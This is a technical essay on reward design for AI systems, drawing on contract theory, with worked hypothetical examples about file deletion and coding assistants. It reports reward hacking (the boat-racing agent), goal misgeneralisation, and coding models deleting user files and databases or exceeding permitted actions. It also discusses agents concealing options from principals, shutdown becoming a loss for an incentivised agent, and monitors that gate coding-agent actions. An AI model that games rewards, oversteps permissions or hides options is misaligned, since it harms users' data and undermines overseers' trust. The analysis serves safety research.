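Σ over *k* Σ over *a* π(*a* | *k*) [Σ over *s* in *k* of *f*(*s*) *r*(*s*, *a*)].

The bracket is the frequency of the category times the average score of the action within it. Individual scores affect the expected score only through this average. If two reward functions have the same average for each action in each category, each available policy has the same expected score under both, so the same policy is best for either one.

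| Score for deleting an unused file | Score for deleting an only copy | Average score for deleting | Policy that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.4 | Delete every old file |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Delete every old file |
| 0 | 4 | 0.4 | Delete every old file |
| 1 | −10 | −0.1 | Leave every old file |

The third row rewards exactly what the developer wants to prevent, yet it trains the same behaviour as the first. The scores differ only in how much random variation they add to training. No penalty protects only the valuable files. If deleting an unused file scores 1, any penalty above 9 for deleting an only copy stops deletion everywhere, and any smaller penalty lets it continue everywhere.

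Changing the mix of training examples has the same effect as changing the penalty. With the original scores, deleting old files no longer raises the average score once more than one in six of them is the only copy. A developer who adds many only copies to the training set to teach the system care may get a system that deletes nothing.

The averages are taken over the scores the algorithm finally uses. If the developer sets a penalty of 10 but the software raises every score below −5 to −5, the average returns to 0.4 and the system deletes everything again.

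Training on a score resembles the averaging contractor, except that the system has no choice of reading rule. A cautious contractor would count only the loss of a valuable document, and one with the familiar instance in mind would count only the unused file. A training score counts both cases, weighting each by how often it occurs. A system that instead reads the instruction "delete old files, but never an only copy" might behave in any of these three ways.

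### Merged outcomes

The contractor's categories grouped outcomes, which come after the action, while the file system's categories group situations, which come before it. This difference changes the main result for the pump. Suppose a repair system trains on the benchmark contract, which gives slightly more than 20 for a sound repair and subtracts 6 for effort. Training compares the average scores of careful and careless jobs, and careful jobs score higher, so the system learns to work carefully even if it cannot tell a sound repair from a hidden fault. Only the grader needs to make that distinction. The averaging contractor went wrong because it recorded one average for "works" and then used that average to calculate what effort was worth.

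Value-based methods can repeat the contractor's mistake. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives a small example with two doors. One leads to a treasure room, where the agent earns 1 at every step, and the other leads to a tiger's room. The agent can tell the doors apart, but it observes both rooms only as "dark", and it can never leave them. Suppose it is equally likely to start at either door or in either room, and always enters when it starts at a door. It is then in the treasure room half the time that it observes "dark". A method that values each door by its running estimate for "dark" gives both doors the same value, although one is worth much more. Adding up the rewards that followed each door would reveal the difference. Giving the part of the algorithm that estimates values access to the true room during training, as in an asymmetric actor-critic,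 would also reveal it.

A developer should therefore check whether the system merges outcomes or situations. A system that merges outcomes can still learn from a well-designed score if the algorithm credits each action with the outcome that actually followed. If the system merges situations that call for different actions, changing the score won't make it act differently in them.

### Tasks with several steps

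In a one-step task, the developer's choice of examples fixes the frequencies. In longer tasks, they also depend on what the system does. Suppose the file system decides earlier in the job whether to make backups. Normally one old file in ten is an only copy, but if the system stops making backups, the share rises to one in five. The average score for deleting then falls from 0.4 to −0.2, so the same reward term that favoured deletion now discourages it.

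*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) constructs a case in which weighting situations by how often the current policy visits them misleads a learning algorithm. The situations come in pairs that the agent cannot tell apart. Staying put switches the agent between the two members of a pair, and one member gives a slightly higher reward for staying than the other. An agent that always moves on rarely visits the member with the lower reward, so the algorithm almost ignores that member when estimating the value of staying. The next policy stays in some pairs and moves on from others, because the estimates reflect the old policy's visits.

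Two reward functions with equal averages under the current policy can still train the system differently later, because their averages can diverge as the system's behaviour changes the mix of cases.

### When training creates the missing distinction

The averaging result assumes that the policy can depend only on the category. A contractor's categories may stay the same for years, but training changes a learned system, partly through differences in reward. If the file system's input shows whether a backup exists, a policy that uses this information can score 0.9 per file by deleting only unused ones. The best policy without it scores 0.4, so the system can earn more reward by learning to separate the cases.

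*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two histories end in the same observation and leave an agent with the same memory, but the right bet is "yes" after one and "no" after the other, each by a clear margin. The agent bets the same way after both, so it must do badly on at least one. Therefore, if an agent's average shortfall from the best possible bets is small enough, it cannot have the same memory after both histories in many such pairs.

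The developer can also use this argument to test whether a system distinguishes the cases. A file system that averages 0.6 on old files must be separating at least some of them, since no policy that treats them alike can average more than 0.4. A poor score is inconclusive, because the system may be merging the cases, or it may be telling them apart and acting badly for some other reason.

The theorem describes agents that already perform well and does not guarantee that training will produce them. If nothing in the input distinguishes a file that is the only copy, the developer has to change the input. Separating the cases gains 0.5 per file at a penalty of 5 and 0.9 at a penalty of 9, but raising the penalty further adds nothing. Large penalties can also hinder learning, because once the system stops deleting, it no longer collects the scores that would show which deletions are safe. Its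 behavior is then self-confirming, as the contractor's shirking was.

A high training score does not show which distinction the system has learned. If most of the training files without a backup are recent, a system that goes by a file's age may score as well as one that checks for a backup. Only experiments can show how the system treats new cases.

### Graders that are coarser than the system

In the reverse case, the system can recognise an only copy but the grader cannot. Suppose the grader measures freed disk space and gives 1 for every deletion. The system deletes everything, as it did when its own categories were too coarse. A developer can tell the two problems apart by comparing the scores for the two kinds of file. If the scores differ, the grader distinguished them and the fault lies in the system or its inputs. If the scores are the same, even a system with perfect categories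 had no reason to spare the only copies, and a larger penalty will not help because the grader never applies it.

Reward hacking means obtaining a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, and a coarse grader makes it more likely. In 2016, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled among targets that earned points and never finished the race. Human raters can be coarse graders in a less obvious way. If they struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, a system trained on their ratings will learn to give pleasing answers.

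Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied contract theory to this problem in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They concluded that gaps in rewards are normal, not signs of careless engineering. These gaps arise for much the same reasons as gaps in contracts, including unforeseen cases and the cost of drafting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also noted that developers do not bargain with machines over rewards, so explanations of incomplete contracts that rely on bargaining carry over less easily.

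In a 1991 model, Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores. Similarly, a developer may have to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that a less reliable reward for cooperative driving still influences the car's behavior.

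One training method removes a distinction on purpose. In some tasks, developers have plenty of simulated data but little from the real world. A network can generalise better if its training hides whether an example was simulated or real. The coarser partition is useful there because the network would otherwise pick up on a distinction that doesn't help in the real task.

The best-known example in the paper is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes and knocks over a vase in its path, because the reward does not cover vases. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase, because she knows that custom and the courts would hold her responsible for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that alignment would require systems that can fill gaps in the same way. In 2018 this was a distant prospect, since a typical trained agent took no written instructions and had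 learned nothing about vases. A current language model can usually infer the unwritten term from a request to move boxes. This solves much of the problem when the task is given in text, but little of it when a system is trained on a score. If the score counts only boxes and going around the vase takes longer, training still favours knocking it over, whatever the system has learned about vases.

### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

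Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the problem of several tasks into a general theorem. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among *N* qualities of its output, with diminishing returns to each. The developer values quality *i* at *w*ᵢ. The evaluation covers only *K* of the qualities and gives weight *r*ᵢ to each one it covers. The agent acts as if it valued a quality at

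- λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and
- (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if it does not,

where λ is the degree to which the score, as opposed to the developer's real aim, drives behaviour.

Every quality the evaluation doesn't cover has less weight relative to every covered one than it ideally would. Because the agent's effort budget is fixed, it puts too little effort into the uncovered qualities. Wang and Huang conclude that any optimised system with finite evaluation will neglect something, whatever method its developers use.

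This follows from the two formulas, but not from finite evaluation alone. A single score causes no distortion if it equals the sum of all the qualities, each multiplied by its true weight *w*ᵢ, because an agent that maximises it does what the developer wants. The number of scores therefore doesn't determine whether there is distortion, although Wang and Huang count a single overall score as covering one dimension and argue that it leaves all the others uncontrolled. The theorem needs some qualities to have no effect on the score, which is often true but has to be checked for each evaluation.

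If an agent has *T* tools, and every pair can interact in a way that needs its own check, there are *T* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2 things to evaluate, or 55 for ten tools and 210 for twenty. A developer who adds two checks per tool covers 36% of them with ten tools and 19% with twenty. Wang and Huang infer that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks. But in their own model, distortion disappears when the evaluation covers nothing, because the agent then values every quality at (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ, which keeps the proportions right. Whether partial coverage increases distortion depends on what it leaves out. A single test of the finished job may also catch many faulty interactions.

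They also propose an index that developers could compute before releasing a system: the agent's weight on a quality divided by that quality's true weight. A covered quality should receive too much effort whenever its weight in the scores, *r*ᵢ, exceeds its true weight, *w*ᵢ. This fails when another quality is rewarded far more. For example, suppose three qualities are equally valuable, with *w*ᵢ = 1, and the scores weight the first at 1.1, weight the second at 10 and ignore the third. If λ = 0.5 and output equals the square root of effort, the first quality's index is 1.05, so it should get more than its ideal third of the effort. It gets only 3.5%, because the agent puts almost all its effort into the second.

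The paper reports no experiments. It suggests giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation ignores, which would be a fair test. Until someone runs it, the theorem supports the modest conclusion that if a score influences behaviour but ignores a quality that takes effort, the system will put too little effort into that quality.

### Developers who do not know every available action

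A principal can also be unaware of things the agent could do. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study this without payments or a participation constraint, which makes their model closer to a developer's position than most contract models are. It works as follows:

1. The agent knows all the available actions, which lie on a scale, and the principal knows only some of them.
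2. The agent may tell the principal about further actions.
3. The principal lists the actions that she permits. She can list only those she knows.
4. The agent learns the circumstances and picks an action from the list. In all circumstances it prefers a higher action than she does.

A principal who knows every available action typically lets the agent choose freely up to a cap. If the principal is less aware, the agent gains by hiding the actions around that cap. She then has to choose between a limit that is somewhat too low and one extra action that is somewhat too high, and she permits the extra action because she knows of nothing in between. If she already knows the action at the cap, the agent has no reason to hide anything.

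In a 2023 working version of the paper, Auster and Pavoni work out a case in which the agent's ideal action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the principal's is lower by β. A fully aware principal would cap actions at 1 − 2β, and the agent hides every action within about 0.83β of that cap. With β = 0.1, a fully aware principal would permit actions up to 0.8, while the unaware principal permits actions up to 0.717 and the single action 0.883. With losses measured as squared distance from each party's ideal, the principal's expected loss is a tenth higher than under full awareness, and the agent's is about two thirds lower.

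The principal can add a clause that lets the agent propose new actions once it knows the circumstances. For a given list, this helps her because the agent can fill the gap with moderate actions. But an agent that expects such a clause may hide more actions at the start. In the example, she gains overall only if she already knows an action within about 1.21β of the cap.

Some evidence from finance fits the model. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 retail investors in Italy. Those who knew less reported that their advisers had offered them fewer products, and they perceived those products as more extreme. These self-reports do not show that advisers deliberately hid the moderate products.

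To hide options, an agent must anticipate how the principal will react. A system that responds to scores in training does not necessarily do this. Hiding options is a more relevant possibility when a capable system drafts a list for a person to approve, though the model alone is not evidence that current systems draft such lists dishonestly.

Another result holds even when the agent does not act strategically. If the principal is aware of every possible action, it makes no difference whether she lists what she permits or what she forbids. If she is unaware of some actions, a list of forbidden ones leaves all the unknown ones open, and the agent has no reason to mention them. Many reward terms are lists of forbidden actions, with a penalty for each bad action the developer thought of. A system that learns by trial and error can then find the others, as happened in the boat race. A list of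 permitted actions prevents this, but it also rules out good actions that the developer did not know about.

### Scores that differ from the developer's values

The factory never set its payments equal to what each outcome was worth to it, and developers need not do so either. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of a reward as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses the reward *r*, and the follower is a language model that maximises it while paying a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Developers use such penalties to keep a model's output fluent. The resulting probability of a response *y* is proportional to

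(original probability of *y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where a larger β holds the model closer to where it started.

Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, using these values as the reward raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%. Exaggerating the difference, with rewards of 0 and 3, raises the share to 69% and the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69, because the larger gap offsets more of the model's original tendency to give slanted answers.

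Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and a bound *B*, the best reward for each prompt gives *B* to every response whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average value the user receives, which is 1.69 in the example. They map their setup onto contract theory, with the response as the outcome, the reward as the contract and the bounds as limited liability. The leader loses nothing by giving the reward, and the follower cannot refuse it. Without the bound, the leader would keep raising the reward for good responses, and the model would drift far from its original behaviour.

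The experiments steered models during text generation, without retraining them. ARGS, one of the two steering methods, uses a reward model to score candidate tokens at each step. The other, controlled decoding, trains a separate network to predict the final reward. The tests used a smoothed version of the threshold and prompts from HH-RLHF and SHP, two public collections of human preferences. The table gives average scores from the reward model.

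| Model and prompts | Steering method | No steering | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | Controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | Controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SHP | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

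Shaping helped in every row, though usually by less than steering itself did. Controlled decoding did not improve the Llama model even with the original reward, so Wang and colleagues left it out of the main results. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 rated the shaped response as good as or better than the unshaped one in about 67% of cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because ties count as successes. The figure would be the same if a third of the comparisons were ties and each version won half of the rest.

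The evidence on bounding rewards is clearer. As Wang and colleagues increased the strength of an unbounded reward, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this decline. Different reward models also often ranked responses differently. Two of them ranked 40% of response pairs in opposite orders and gave the same response the top score out of ten for only a fifth of the prompts. A gain in one grader's scores may therefore bring little gain in another's, although shaping still produced small gains when a different reward model scored the responses.

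Wang and colleagues choose the best reward for each prompt separately, so their theorem assumes that the model can respond differently to each. ARGS comes close to meeting this assumption because it uses the reward model's own distinctions at every token. Training, which they leave to future work, may not meet it. Suppose the penalty for deleting an only copy is 20, and the file system starts by deleting half of all old files and cannot tell only copies from the rest. The original scores average −1.1 for deletion, and with β = 1 training cuts the deletion rate to 25%. A threshold reward with a bound of 3 instead gives 3 to the better action for each file and 0 to the worse one. Deleting is better for nine files in ten, so deletion averages 2.7 and leaving the file averages 0.3, and training raises the deletion rate to 92%. The threshold keeps the order of the two actions for each file but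 discards the size of the harm, which was the only reason the original scores reduced deletion.

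## Writing, testing and revising reward terms

The file system deleted almost everything because it could not tell only copies from other files. A developer can look for gaps like this before they do damage, in five steps:

1. List the distinctions that a reward term depends on.
2. Test whether the system makes each one, using pairs of cases that differ in nothing else.
3. Choose between adding training cases, adding an input, rewording the term and coarsening it.
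4. Retrain the system.
5. Test it again on cases where the old and new categories disagree.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a coding assistant to tidy up software projects and penalizes "destructive" commands, by which the developer means deletions that nobody can undo. Deleting a folder scores 1 if the user can get the contents back and −4 if not, and leaving it alone scores 0. A program scores each deletion by trying to restore the folder. In training, 30% of the folders are unrecoverable, and the assistant treats all deletions alike. Deleting therefore averages 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the assistant learns to delete almost nothing, and users complain about the clutter.

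### Listing the distinctions

Whether a command is "destructive" could depend on whether it really removes data, whether a copy survives, whether the user or the assistant created the data, and whether the user asked for the deletion. The developer should write down each distinction and say which side of it the penalty applies to.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. During training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. Scores for avoiding destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% to 88%, according to the blogger thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. OpenAI also added cautionary instructions to the prompt, so the new reward may not explain the whole rise. The scores also don't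 show whether earlier models failed to recognise that the edits were the user's, or recognised this but had no reason to leave them alone.

If the list is incomplete, harm can occur in cases that no test covers. OpenAI's later test of destructive actions measured whether a model overwrote a user's changes. In July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The Decoder reports that in some cases the model tried to change the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory and wiped the directory by mistake. This can happen without a missing distinction or a bad reward, since a model that treats a home directory as valuable can still be wrong about what a command will delete. A sandbox, which limits the files that commands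 can reach, protects against such slips better than a reward term.

A developer can have several models read the same text to help complete the list, because the models tend to disagree where the text is unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that each put two values in conflict, and scored every response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

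They then checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Three judge models, voting by majority, found that all five broke it on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. When all five responses seem to break the rules, the rules may be contradictory or unclear. The judges also interpreted the document differently. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, and their agreement was 0.42 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

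Disagreement between judges matters more when developers train on their verdicts. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle, and these judgments become the training signal. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five judge models 1,000 real conversations and 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Small individual differences could produce this much disagreement, since five judges who each strayed independently from a common answer 13% of the time would split in about half of the conversations. For two rules, the figure was above 85%, which would require each judge to stray nearly a third of the time.

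Neither study shows that the models lacked a concept, because the models may have understood the same distinctions and disagreed about which ones the text required. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) also points out that outsiders do not know which version of a specification a developer used to train a given model. A model that seems to misread the current text may have learned from an older one.

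### Testing with matched pairs

For the second step, the developer writes 200 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair ask the assistant to tidy up a folder with the same name and contents, but only one of the two folders has a complete copy in Git, a program that stores past versions of a project. The other has no copy anywhere. The developer asks the assistant which folder the user could get back, and separately records which folders it deletes.

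The answers, the actions and the training scores together point to the problem:

| Can the system tell the two cases apart when asked? | Does it act differently? | Do the scores differ? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, and its input is the same in both | No | Yes | Missing information |
| No, although its input differs | No | Yes | Missing distinction |
| Yes | No | No | The score does not reward the distinction |
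| Yes | No | Yes | Training has not taught the system to use the distinction |

The assistant picks the right folder in 103 of the 200 pairs, no better than guessing, because its input includes the folder's name and contents but nothing from Git. When the developer adds Git's status report to the request, the assistant picks the right folder in 188 pairs. It already had the concept of a recoverable deletion and lacked only the information needed to apply it.

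However, the assistant still deletes very little. When it can see the status report, it deletes only the recoverable folder in 16 pairs, only the unrecoverable one in 8, and neither in the other 176. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the assistant acts on the difference. The developer needs both the question and the record of actions, because an assistant that rarely deletes anything will treat most pairs alike whether or not it knows the difference.

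The test doesn't work if the paired cases differ in a second way. For example, if every recoverable folder is called "build", the assistant can pass by reading the name. Some pairs should reverse the usual pattern, with a recoverable folder that looks important and an unrecoverable one that looks like clutter.

Sometimes the score causes the error. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a web page from a recording of the original. A screenshot showed an animated counter mid-count, at "104+", and the agent wrote "104+" into the new page as fixed text. The reference it had to match did not distinguish passing values from final ones, so the agent had no incentive to build a working counter, even if it could tell them apart.

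### Inferring a system's categories from its choices

Matched pairs test one distinction at a time. A developer with several complete guesses about how a system sees its task can use the system's choices to decide between them, as Yılmaz and colleagues do for their agent with mistaken beliefs.

Their method builds on the payments that the principal would offer if it knew those beliefs. Suppose the agent is in situation *s*. Write *μ*(*s*′ | *a*) for the true probability that action *a* leads to situation *s*′, and *m*(*s*′ | *a*) for the probability the agent assigns to it. Let *b*(*s*′) be the payment if *s*′ follows, *c*(*a*) the cost of the action, and *V*(*s*′) what the agent expects to gain from then on. The cheapest way to induce action *a* is to minimise

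Σ *μ*(*s*′ | *a*) *b*(*s*′)

subject to *b*(*s*′) ≥ 0 and, for every other action *a*′,

Σ *m*(*s*′ | *a*) [*b*(*s*′) + *V*(*s*′)] − *c*(*a*) ≥ Σ *m*(*s*′ | *a*′) [*b*(*s*′) + *V*(*s*′)] − *c*(*a*′).

This is a linear programme because the cost and the constraints are linear in the payments. The principal solves it for each action and chooses the action that leaves it best off. It works backwards from the last step of the task because *V* depends on later payments.

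A principal that does not know the agent's beliefs can learn about them as follows:

1. It lists candidate models of the agent and gives them equal probability.
2. It draws one candidate at random, according to the current probabilities, and offers the payments that would be best if that candidate were correct.
3. It observes the agent's actions and raises the probability of the candidates that predicted them.
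4. It repeats the second and third steps in every round.

The principal can learn about the agent's beliefs only from the agent's choices. The outcome of each action depends on the real environment, so it provides no further evidence about those beliefs.

Yılmaz and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with five situations, three actions and 200 rounds, averaging the results over 20 trials. Each list had 300 candidate models of the agent, including the real one. When each round had three steps, the principal converged on the real model with all five lists. With one step per round, it sometimes didn't, because the agent rarely or never reached some situations and several candidates predicted the same behaviour in the others. Even small errors about the agent's beliefs could leave the principal much worse off.

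Yılmaz and colleagues then removed the real model from the lists. The principal no longer converged reliably, even though the closest remaining candidate was almost identical to the real model. Several candidates kept some probability to the end, so the principal did not settle on the best payments. The researchers also had to make the updating rule more forgiving, because one wrong prediction would otherwise have reduced a candidate's probability to zero. Lists with candidates closer to the real model still led to smaller losses. The paper offers no theoretical guarantee for the method, even when the list contains the real model.

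A developer's list will often lack the right model, because the developer cannot list a category they have not thought of. Suppose the developer guesses that the coding assistant avoids all deletions, deletions outside "build" folders, or only unrecoverable deletions. If the assistant actually decides by the folder's age, the procedure will still favour whichever guess fits best. The developer can detect this by checking how well the best guess predicts the assistant's choices. If the assistant repeats its choice 95% of the time when given the same request twice, but the best guess predicts only 71% of its choices, the list is probably missing something.

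The method also requires the principal to see every action and know its cost. It therefore can't be used with the pump contractor, whose effort is hidden, but a developer can usually read every command a coding assistant runs.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it is suitable | In the coding case | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add training cases | The input shows the difference, but the system does not use it | Add tasks in which similar folders differ only in whether a copy exists | The system learns a shortcut that fits the new cases |
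| Add an input | Nothing in the input shows the difference | Show Git's status report with every request | The system still answers at chance, or the report is too long to fit |
| Reword the term | A reader understands the distinction but not where the term draws the line | Define "destructive" and give examples on both sides | Judgments improve only on cases that resemble the examples |
| Coarsen the term | The distinction is too unreliable or expensive to use | Penalise every deletion that bypasses the trash folder | The system leaves useful work undone or finds another way to delete |

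The coding assistant needs the status report first. Without it, neither more training cases nor a better definition of "destructive" would have helped.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) provides evidence on both inputs and wording. Beno tested models as monitors that check each action of a coding agent before it runs. Most were decision models, which return a probability for each yes-or-no question instead of writing text. The test set had 2,643 synthetic actions and 28 rules, including one against permanent deletion. Many of the harmless actions closely resembled harmful ones, much as in matched pairs. Some moved a file to the trash, and others only reported what a command would delete.

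When Beno cut off long actions after the first 16 kilobytes, 19 of 21 models caught fewer hazards. Ten of them dropped from 100% to 65.2%, which suggests they all lacked the same evidence. Only 20 actions were long enough for this test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Beno also compared one-sentence rules with longer versions that added examples and counterexamples. With the longer rules, all 23 models caught more hazards, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. In a further version, Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions. The table gives results for five models.

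| Model | Hazards caught: short rules | Hazards caught: with examples | Hazards caught: examples without names | Harmless actions interrupted: short rules | Harmless actions interrupted: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| SubQ Snap | 90.4% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 17.1% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 87.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| Clef Flash | 54.0% | 80.1% | 70.1% | 12.3% | 11.1% |
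| Celeris-1 | 53.4% | 70.9% | 63.2% | 10.3% | 4.8% |

The strong models did just as well without the names, so they could already identify the commands that delete permanently. The short rules had not specified which actions count as hazards. Clef Flash and Celeris-1 did worse without the names, which suggests that they had also relied on the examples for information about the commands. In 16 new scenarios, 22 of the 23 models also caught more hazards with the longer rules.

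These results may overstate how badly the models did with the short rules. The correct answers followed the detailed boundaries, so a model that read a short rule in a narrower but reasonable way may have been scored as missing a hazard. Language models also wrote and labelled the cases, and Beno works for a company that is building such a monitor.

Developers can also tell the judges how to read a rule. He et al. took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and added one of twelve instructions based on legal practice, such as reading the rule narrowly or according to its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction, but for one rule only a few of the instructions helped. Judges can also agree on a wrong reading. If they all read "destructive" narrowly, for example, they might agree that overwriting a file is fine.

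A reworded term needs testing alongside the terms it will be used with. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies judges that apply a rule differently when it is part of a longer list than when it appears alone. It cites evidence that judges assess rubric items more accurately in separate requests than all at once.

Coarsening would be a reasonable alternative for the coding assistant. The assistant can tell from a command whether a deletion bypasses the trash, and can use that as a proxy for whether the user can undo the deletion. But the clutter takes up space until somebody decides what is safe to lose and empties the trash.

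### Retraining and testing again

With Git's report in its input, the assistant can earn 0.7 per task by deleting only recoverable folders, instead of 0 by deleting nothing. In ordinary new tasks after retraining, it deletes 91% of recoverable folders and 4% of unrecoverable ones, for an average score of 0.59. If the average had stayed near zero, the assistant would probably still have been deleting too rarely to discover which deletions score well. The developer could then have trained it on examples of good deletions first.

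A high average can hide a shortcut, so the last step uses cases chosen to reveal one:

| Folder or file | Old category | New category | Deleted after first retraining | Deleted after second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy in Git | Destructive | Recoverable | 91% | 90% |
| Not in Git, but one command can recreate it | Destructive | Recoverable | 7% | 86% |
| No copy anywhere | Destructive | Unrecoverable | 4% | 3% |
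| In Git, but with new edits that Git has not stored | Destructive | Unrecoverable | 83% | 5% |

The old and new categories disagree in the first two rows, and the assistant handles only the first correctly. It has learned to check whether Git lists a file, not whether the user can get it back. This shortcut is more dangerous in the last row, where the old and new categories agree. The developer should therefore also test cases where the new category disagrees with any simpler rule the assistant might have learned.

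The developer adds both kinds of case to the training set, retrains the assistant and tests it on fresh examples. The scoring program must also detect lost edits. If it checks only that Git can restore some version of the file, it is too coarse for more training to help.

Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. In an early experiment, published in 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. Its training had never rewarded it for distinguishing between reaching the coin and reaching the end, so the result did not show that it was unable to recognise a coin.

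A flawed reward can also affect behaviour in unrelated tasks. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment can develop into broader misalignment. The final test should therefore include some tasks unrelated to the reward.

Rare failures require much larger tests. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal simulations found destructive behaviour at a rate of 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If these are rates per task, a tester would need to run about 5,300 ordinary tasks, on average, to see one failure by GPT-5.6 Sol and about 33,000 to see one by GPT-5.5. A few hundred matched pairs can reveal such failures only if the pairs concentrate on the situations that cause them.

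### Measuring whether an agent responds to incentives

A developer might also offer a running system a contract, promising it something in return for good work. This works only if the promise changes what the system does. Su proposes measuring the effect by changing one lever at a time, such as a bonus, a memory allowance or permission to use a tool, on randomly chosen tasks. The measure, incentive elasticity, is the percentage change in the principal's return on investment divided by the percentage change in the lever. Su counts something as an incentive only if the agent can observe it before acting, it depends on verified results, and it changes what the agent can do or receive.

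Su tested this with 60 tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting or combining figures from a table, each run once under each of four conditions. In two of the conditions, Su told the agent in the prompt that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the ordinary set-up, the agent solved 54 tasks after a neutral prompt and 52 after the incentive prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.62). Most of the tasks were so easy that the agent nearly always solved them, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

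In the other set-up, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger reasoning budget, checked every answer, and allowed a second attempt after a failure. The agent then solved all 60 tasks with either prompt. Su treats this as evidence that allocating resources works where persuasion does not. But a stronger model with a second attempt would do better even if it did not respond to incentives. Incentive elasticity has the same problem, because it measures the principal's return and not the agent's choices.

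The developer of the coding assistant could run a cleaner test by keeping the model, tools and budget fixed and stating in the request that the penalty for an unrecoverable deletion is 0, 4 or 40 points. If the assistant's choices do not change with the penalty, the penalty is not working as an incentive. If they do change, the assistant may still be treating a large penalty as information about what the developer cares about. To separate these explanations, the developer could then attach the points to something arbitrary, such as the order in which the assistant deletes files, where they would reveal little about what anyone wants.

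A strong response would have a drawback. Su warns that rewards that make continued operation valuable to an agent also make being shut down a loss for it.

### Whether more capable systems will share human categories

Much of this testing might seem necessary only for now. A more capable system has learned more about how people categorize things, so it may understand "destructive" as intended without examples.

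Some evidence supports this. Beno's strong models already knew what the commands did, while the weak ones seemed to need examples. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest model scored 0.83 for not overwriting a user's changes, the middle one 0.81 and the smallest 0.73. The later GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, according to OpenAI's safety overview. OpenAI also gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

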